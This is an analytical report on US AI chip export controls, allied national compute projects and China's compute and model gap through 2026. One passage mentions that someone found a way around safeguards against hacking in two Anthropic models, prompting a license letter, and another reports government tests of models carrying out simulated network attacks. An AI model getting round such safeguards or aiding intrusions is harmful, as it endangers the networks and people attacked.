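Washington's main grouping for its technology partners is Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supplies of minerals, energy and chips for AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed its founding declaration in December 2025, and that 25 had signed by August 2026. India joined in February, when Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state in charge of the initiative, said the signatories were rejecting "weaponised dependency," according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). The European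 Commission signed for the EU in June, and its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the step as a contribution to Europe's own technological sovereignty.

In November ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to treat the security of AI supply chains as a shared responsibility. A Chinese news report, 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), lists America's nine partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Five of them (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) signed despite their resentment at having been in the middle group in 2025.

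The declaration creates working groups but no common list of controlled technology and no binding limits on exports to China, so signing it commits a country to little. Buyers also gain little by signing. The State Department announced Singapore's signature on November 15, and the next day BIS filed the rule that again required licenses to send advanced chips there. Some EU members still hesitated because they feared that broad American rules would limit Europe's freedom to regulate technology. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) had reported their resistance a few days earlier.

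### National clusters with American chips

All four of the larger buyers are building computing capacity of their own, and almost all of it depends on American chips.

| Buyer | Group in the 2025 rule | National compute | Joined Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 10 countries top, 17 middle | Seven planned sites with at least 100,000 chips each | June 2026 |
| India | Middle | More than 38,000 GPUs in the government's program by the end of 2025 | February 2026 |
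| South Korea | Top | More than 260,000 Nvidia GPUs announced in October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Japan | Top | Domestic models and compute as a fallback, and a national supercomputer with Nvidia GPUs | December 2025 |

In July 2026, the European Commission offered €10 billion for seven planned AI data centers, which the EU calls gigafactories, and it hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). Each would be about four times as powerful as the AI data centers now running in the EU. Together they would have at least 700,000 chips, not many more than the roughly 550,000 that *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes to xAI's Colossus 2 alone. The Commission expects to choose the builders in early 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica*), so none of the sites will be running soon.

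The gigafactories alone could not fulfill the EU's trade pledge. If their builders spent 65 percent of the €30 billion budget (about $34 billion) on servers and networking, as Google did with its infrastructure budget, that would be about $22 billion, a little over half of the promised $40 billion. The rest would have to come from private data centers. European electricity can cost two or three times as much as American or Chinese electricity, which makes it harder to attract private investment.

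South Korea has ordered more chips relative to its size. Nvidia said in October 2025 that the government, Samsung, SK and Hyundai would each get about 50,000 GPUs and the internet company Naver about 60,000. If each chip needs roughly 2 kW, as at Stargate Abilene, these 260,000 GPUs would need about 520 MW. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a Korean data center takes 40 months to open, so construction may delay these clusters more than export policy does. Because Samsung and SK Hynix make memory that Nvidia needs, South Korea has more leverage in a shortage than a country that only buys chips, although a memory maker that withheld supplies would also hurt its best customer.

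Japan's planned supercomputer shows how hard it is to avoid American chips, even for a country with its own computer industry. Its predecessor, Fugaku, which opened in 2020, runs entirely on Fujitsu-designed processors. In August 2025 the national research institute RIKEN announced that the new machine, due around 2030, would combine Fujitsu processors with Nvidia GPUs.

India's approach relies more on renting and on foreign partners. Its government subsidizes access to GPUs that private companies operate, and supports models trained on Indian languages, such as Sarvam. *Sovereign by necessity?* mentions a supercomputer in India that the UAE is paying for. India's stated aim is useful AI in health care and education, which requires far less computing power than matching the best American models.

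### Who runs the data centers

A government can have a data center on its own soil and still depend on a foreign company to run it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines how often this happens. The researchers searched for projects in 193 countries with an AI search tool, checked its sources by hand, and found 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Because few projects had published chip counts, they used investment as a proxy for computing power.

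| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of value, AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 0% |
| Unidentified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few but very large projects. Their 48 percent share is a minimum for this sample, because some of the unidentified operators may also be American. If all were, the share would be 84 percent. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about three-quarters of the value, both overall and for AI projects alone.

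The sample may be unrepresentative. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals, the Korean order and the EU's gigafactory plans. They probably missed many Chinese sites, and American cloud companies publicize their investments more than most of their competitors do, which would raise the American companies' measured share. A newer count nonetheless suggests a similar dependence. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, CNAS found in April 2026 that about 70 percent of national AI projects involved a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American.

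When an American company operates a data center abroad, the US government keeps some influence over the exported chips inside it. The government can claim authority over a company such as Amazon wherever it does business, and could order it to stop serving a particular customer in Frankfurt or Mumbai. Richardson and colleagues caution that this legal claim does not guarantee control, because the host country has its own laws and can send inspectors or police to the site.

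If a German university owns and runs its own Nvidia cluster, Washington has much less power over its daily work. Washington can refuse licenses for more chips, but the installed ones keep running. If owners replace chips every four years, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, local ownership protects a buyer for only a few years, but that is long enough to outlast many political disputes. National clusters therefore offer some independence even when all their chips are American.

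### The license letter of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreigner, whether abroad or in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, describe the episode in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Press reports suggested officials acted after someone found a way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it turned the models off for everyone, including customers who reached them through the large cloud platforms.

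A second letter, on June 26, exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos, the more specialized model. International access to Fable returned on July 1, with tighter safeguards. Most foreign customers lost access to Fable for less than three weeks, but the government had published no criteria for its decision and at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, according to lawyers, export controls had never before stopped the use of a running model, rather than a shipment of chips or a transfer of weights.

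French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. A government with its own chips and a downloaded open model could have kept working through June, but buying more Nvidia chips would not have protected a customer who used them only to call an American model over the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that smaller countries keep copies of open model weights and enough computing power to run them. They estimate this would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for trying to train a frontier model.

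It is harder to show that the letter changed what allies did. The Commission raised its planned number of gigafactories from five to seven and opened bidding four weeks after Fable returned, but it had been planning such sites since February 2025. Its package of laws on technological sovereignty came before it signed Pax Silica on June 25, so officials must have prepared most of the package before the letter. The Commission signed while Fable was still unavailable in Europe. Ten countries joined Pax Silica that week, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Losing an American model evidently did not stop them from joining an American-led group, though officials had presumably agreed to sign well before June 12.

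### Looking elsewhere

In January 2025 Polish industry experts warned that the chip caps might push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, as Polskie Radio's *Polish AI ambitions threatened by U.S. chip export limits* (2025) reported. Buyers in Europe, India, South Korea and Japan have shown little sign of doing this. Huawei cannot meet demand even in China, and the BIS warning of May 2025 makes certain Ascend chips risky to use elsewhere. The underlying problem is that no other country comes close to making equivalents of the latest American chips, as Swissinfo's article on the Swiss quota notes.

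South Korea has come closer than most allies to having its own alternative to Nvidia's chips. In July 2025, the electronics company LG said it would run its Exaone models on chips from the Korean designer FuriosaAI. These chips can replace some of Nvidia's for running trained models, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so they depend on much the same factories as Nvidia's. American jurisdiction extends to those factories, so a more powerful Korean design could still require an American license.

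American cloud providers are easier to replace than American chips. Mistral, a French AI company, runs one of the EU's largest AI data centers near Paris. But a Commission report from June 2026, which McNeil quotes, lists five American companies as the bloc's largest cloud providers and predicts that European businesses and authorities will keep relying on American AI. It warns that this dependence could interrupt services and expose data to foreign governments. Mistral's data center uses Nvidia chips, so a customer who moves there from Microsoft still depends on an American chip supplier.

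Open models are the most practical alternative. Many of the best are Chinese, but once a government has downloaded one, it can run it without permission from the Chinese or American government. Open models are still somewhat weaker than the best closed ones. In a British and American government test in July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That gap matters for cyber defense, but much less for tasks like summarizing tax letters. The US government was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models that summer, which could affect their use by American companies and those companies' partners.

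Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal, and Europe built Galileo at great expense in response, despite decades of alliance. This suggests that assurances alone do not satisfy a dependent ally. But Europe already knew how to build satellites, whereas it has no equivalent of Nvidia or TSMC and would need many years to create one that could produce a competitive chip.

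Continued purchases are weak evidence of trust, because a Korean or Polish buyer who needs AI chips in 2026 will order from Nvidia whether or not it expects Washington to be reliable in 2030. Mistrust is easier to see where buyers have a choice, as with models and cloud operators, where both governments and companies have started to keep a second option. So far, most of them are reducing the damage a cutoff would do rather than leaving American suppliers.

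A European hospital that no longer wants to rely on an American cloud such as Microsoft's may move to a local one that buys Nvidia chips. Microsoft then loses a customer, but Nvidia still makes a sale. In a shortage, such sales may also leave fewer chips for American buyers. The amounts are small so far. The planned European gigafactories and the Korean order add up to about 960,000 chips, less than 7 percent of the 14.3 million accelerators that American companies would have at home by the end of 2025, according to a forecast cited by CSIS.

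## What chip denial has done to China's AI developers

Chinese developers have been losing access to American chips in stages since October 2022, and buyers in Europe and Asia fear the same will happen to them. The Chinese developers' record is the best available evidence on whether building clusters at home and denying chips abroad gives the United States a lead. By late 2026 American companies had far more compute than Chinese ones, but by most measurements the best American models were only three to nine months ahead, short of the one to two years Aschenbrenner had wanted.

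### Why the compute counts disagree

CSIS forecast 14.3 million American AI chips and 4.6 million Chinese ones for the end of 2025, counting all chips equally regardless of computing power. The forecast left out smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also leaves these out, but weights chips by computing power and sorts them by owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports a newer count, from October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) measures the power capacity of all kinds of data centers, building by building.

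| Count | Unit | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, end of 2025 | Chips | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Epoch AI by owner, end of 2025 | Share of world compute | Over 70% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 14 to 1 |
| Epoch AI by location, since 2022 | Share of world compute | 72% | About 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Everlyn and colleagues, end of 2026 | Data center power | 56 GW | Over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 |

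Much of the disagreement comes from the units. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia will make about 6 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of 4 to 1. But Huawei's newest chip has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300, so the ratio in total compute is roughly 25 to 1. That ratio also depends on how chips are converted to a common unit. Somala and Bye's figures imply that a B300 equals 3.5 H100s, while Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, count it as 2.5, which would make the ratio about 20 to 1.

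CSIS's Chinese total of 4.6 million chips also shrinks when converted the same way. It consists of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million later chips for the Chinese market, mainly H20s, and 1.9 million Huawei Ascends. If each A800 or H800 equals one H100, each H20 about 0.15, and each Ascend 0.76 (Cottier and Bye's figure for the 910C), the total is 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This estimate is generous because the A800 and the older Ascends are weaker than assumed here, and because Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

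Counts of total operations can mislead even more. CSIS credits five American laboratories with 8,840 exaflops at the end of 2024 (an exaflop is a billion billion operations a second) and compares this with the 300 exaflops that China planned for its national computing network, a ratio of about 30 to 1. It rates each H100 at 4,000 trillion operations a second, Nvidia's highest figure for 8-bit arithmetic. But *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) gives China's target in 32-bit arithmetic, which is much slower. An H100 performs about 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, so by that measure the American laboratories had about 150 exaflops, half of China's target. Neither comparison is very useful for AI, since developers do most of their training in 16 or 8 bits.

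Epoch AI's two ratios are closer than they look. Adding its median estimate of smuggled chips would bring China's total to about 2 million H100-equivalents and lower the ratio by owner from 14:1 to about 7:1. Counting rented chips would lower it further. Outsiders also miss some Chinese sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats counts of known Chinese clusters as lower bounds, and Everlyn and colleagues found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ 15-fold. Most of this evidence fits an American lead of between 5:1 and 10:1.

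### How far behind the models are

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models on nine benchmarks in cyber operations, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the results into one ability score for each model, taking into account the difficulty of each task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as good. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

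The lag was only about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, so developers could not have trained on them. DeepSeek estimates the lag at three to six months in its own technical paper, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

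The gap looks smaller when measured in percent than in months. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6 percent for June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it has "closed almost completely." Such figures depend heavily on how hard the tests are. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 solved 97 percent of one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 solved all of them, but on difficult hacking challenges DeepSeek V4 scored 32 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent. An average based mostly on nearly solved tests will show a small gap even if the models differ widely on harder ones. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind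 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent overall in the British and American cyberattack test of July, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models.

Measuring the gap in months is also ambiguous, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Scores jump with new releases, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 50 in January and 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind the January model or two months behind the July one. CAISI avoids having to choose between them by fitting a smooth trend to each country's models.

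The longest series, from Epoch AI, shows that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, Epoch AI has compared open models with closed ones and puts the lag at four months. A September report from Mozilla, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the same figure. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this is a fair guide to the lag of the newest Chinese models. In early December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days. It was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score.

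### What the developers say about shortage

Until the autumn of 2026, Chinese companies could make up for missing chips by renting compute overseas. After BIS restricted rentals, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in late November that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas compute. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) blames the new limits for delays to Z.ai's flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the whole industry in similar terms.

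Moonshot's forecast gives a rough idea of the effect. A company's newest model is on average half a release interval old, so doubling the interval from six months to twelve would add about three months to the average lag, assuming each new model was as good at release as it would otherwise have been. The resulting lag would be close to what *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) forecasts, which is up to nine months. But Moonshot was describing a complete cutoff, and BIS can still license rentals case by case.

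The other limit in these reports concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and other documents, which found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods and linked them to the chip shortage. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) goes further, saying that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If so, some of the compute American companies use for their own models also helps their rivals, and chip controls can't stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defenses against distillation in the same month that BIS restricted rentals, so any slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to either measure alone.

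Chinese developers also learned to do more with the chips they had. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 rule. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher.

China's AI developers have moved to domestic chips mainly for running finished models. Li (2026) described this split in July 2026 in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. One reason is that software for domestic chips is unreliable. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on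 a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim alongside leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems.

### Did the controls push China toward open models?

Many Chinese developers publish their models for free download, which DW describes as a response to the chip curbs. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence on GitHub, the site where most programmers share code. They studied the weeks around four American measures: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each project they counted forks, the copies developers make to use or change someone else's code.

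Jin and colleagues found that weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project in activity they assigned to China and by 0.012 in activity they assigned to the United States. They also compared these projects with other software to check whether Chinese programmers had simply become more active on GitHub. The difference between the countries was largest around the export controls, as one would expect if denial mattered more than American subsidies.

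The study can't identify countries reliably, however. Jin and colleagues assigned activity by the hour of the day, counting hours through 17 as Chinese and later ones as American. GitHub's records use universal time, so the "Chinese" hours cover three-quarters of the day, including most of the European working day and the morning in New York. If forks were spread evenly over the day, a worldwide burst of interest would raise the Chinese figure three times as much as the American one. The measured rise was 12 times as large, so the crude method may not explain all of it. The timing is also a problem, because DeepSeek released V3 on December 26, 2024, less than four weeks after the December controls, and programmers had good reason to copy its code regardless of the controls.

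Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese research on making AI more efficient grew relative to American research after 2022. They classified papers by words in the title and abstract, such as "quantization" (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits) and "low-latency." But they compared the number of contributions from each country, not the share of each country's research that dealt with efficiency. Chinese AI research was growing fast overall, so work on efficiency would have grown even if Chinese researchers' priorities had stayed the same.

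Researchers who link the chip controls to China's open models claim only an association, and their own reading of Chinese policy points to other causes. Beijing had encouraged open innovation since 2015, seven years before the first broad chip controls. The House Homeland Security Committee calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on China. A chip shortage could still have made that strategy more attractive, because a company that can't serve millions of foreign users from its own data centers can let them run the model themselves.

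Open release has worked well for spreading Chinese models. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers mention these models in papers at similar rates, but that the models hardly appear in American patents. They suspect that companies' lawyers keep the names out. Chip denial cannot limit this influence, because users run the models on their own chips.

### How much of the gap comes from denial

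American companies would outspend Chinese ones even without U.S. chip restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The chip shortage may hold down Chinese revenue, but it is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

*Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, gives figures that roughly separate the effect of the controls from that of lower spending. It estimates that American companies invested four to five times as much as Chinese ones, and that Huawei's systems delivered about half as much compute for the money as the systems Americans could buy. Together these estimates imply an American lead in compute of about 9 to 1, near the upper end of the measured range. If the controls ended and Chinese companies spent the same amount on Nvidia's chips, the ratio would fall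 to about 4.5 to 1.

If compute and algorithms together improve tenfold a year, as in Aschenbrenner's trend lines, a ninefold handicap amounts to a lag of eleven to twelve months. American spending accounts for about eight of those months and denial for fewer than four. The Institute for Progress's H200 estimates give denial a larger role. In the mildest scenario, allowing sales would cut the ratio for new chips from 21:1 to 4:1, which by the same arithmetic would shorten the lag by almost nine months. Even then, a lag of about seven months would remain.

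The two results differ mainly because the forum post's figures hold Chinese budgets fixed, while the Institute for Progress expects Chinese companies to spend more when they can buy better chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent's $35 billion order for graphics cards suggests that they had money available, but it was only about 5 percent of what the four largest American companies planned to spend in 2026. Denial therefore seems to account for a substantial part of the compute gap, perhaps a third to a half, but American spending would give the United States a clear lead even without it.

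Both calculations predict a longer lag between American and Chinese models than anyone has measured recently. National compute totals are probably the wrong input, because American companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Parrack's estimate that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart implies a lag of six to seven months, which fits the measurements better. Distillation and published research also help the country that is behind.

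The record doesn't fit well with the claim that chip denial widened the American lead. Chinese companies' share of the world's compute has fallen over time, according to Epoch AI, yet their models have stayed within months of the frontier through three rounds of tighter controls. They might have caught up entirely without the controls, but there is no way to know. The controls also took effect slowly. Nvidia's Chinese customers bought hundreds of thousands of A800s and H800s before October 2023 and kept using them, and when those ran short, companies rented chips. Denial has been seriously tested only since the rental rule of November 2026.

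### Whether one large cluster is enough

Harithas objected to relying on national totals, arguing that China needs only one large enough cluster. This assumes that Beijing will concentrate its chips. He thought China could probably build clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 GPUs as American ones grew, and might hide them among aluminum smelters or beside a large dam, where heavy power use attracts no attention.

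The counterargument is that the size required keeps rising, and he accepts this for the long run. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* adds that Chinese demand for compute is growing exponentially, so the shortage will get worse even as Huawei makes more chips.

The largest sites in 2026 support the reply more than the objection. Cottier and Bye used satellite pictures to estimate the power of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips it held. Their estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. After a broad search, they found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed it. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028,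 about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

Huawei had enough chips for a larger cluster than Horinger. It had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and Horinger received only about 11 percent of the 910Cs available to install by August. Either China did not concentrate its chips as Harithas expected, or it did so at a site that has not been found in satellite images. Power is unlikely to have been the obstacle, even though Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2.

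The largest cluster serving a Chinese company may be one that Oracle was building for ByteDance in Southeast Asia. At perhaps 570,000 H100-equivalents, it would be half the size of Colossus 2 and larger than anything Harithas thought China needed in the near term. The threshold objection was largely right until BIS restricted such rentals.

It also takes less compute to follow than to lead. CNAS estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a laboratory that matches American models eight months late needs only half as much compute for each one. That helps explain how Chinese developers have stayed close with much smaller sites. The rising amount of compute needed for the most advanced models could keep China from taking the lead long before it stops China from competing.

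### Self-reliance before and after the controls

Critics argue that the controls created the market Huawei needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a November 2026 New York Times report that Huawei, which President Trump tried to cripple in his first term, had become central to China's AI effort. In the year to April 2026, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's largest source of AI compute, at least by the chips' rated speed. Epoch AI attributes this change to the pause in Nvidia's official sales.

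Chinese chipmakers can gain market share without making more chips. Suppose China makes one unit of compute a year and imports three, so that domestic chips have a quarter of the market. If imports fall to one unit, the domestic share doubles to half, but Chinese factories make no more than before and developers get half as much compute in total.

Defenders of the controls reply that China would have pursued domestic chips anyway. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that China had been producing chips for years before the AI boom, and Jin and colleagues point out that technological self-reliance was a national priority in the 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016. But Jin and colleagues also cite earlier research suggesting that American restrictions spurred Chinese companies to replace foreign technology.

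Chinese officials wanted domestic chips well before 2022, but AI developers kept buying Nvidia's for as long as they could because the chips were faster and the software worked. The controls changed what developers did much more than what Beijing wanted. Chinese regulators also pushed developers away from Nvidia in 2025 and 2026 by keeping out H20s and most H200s that American rules allowed. A company that has rewritten its training software for Huawei's chips has less reason to go back to Nvidia, whichever government made it switch.
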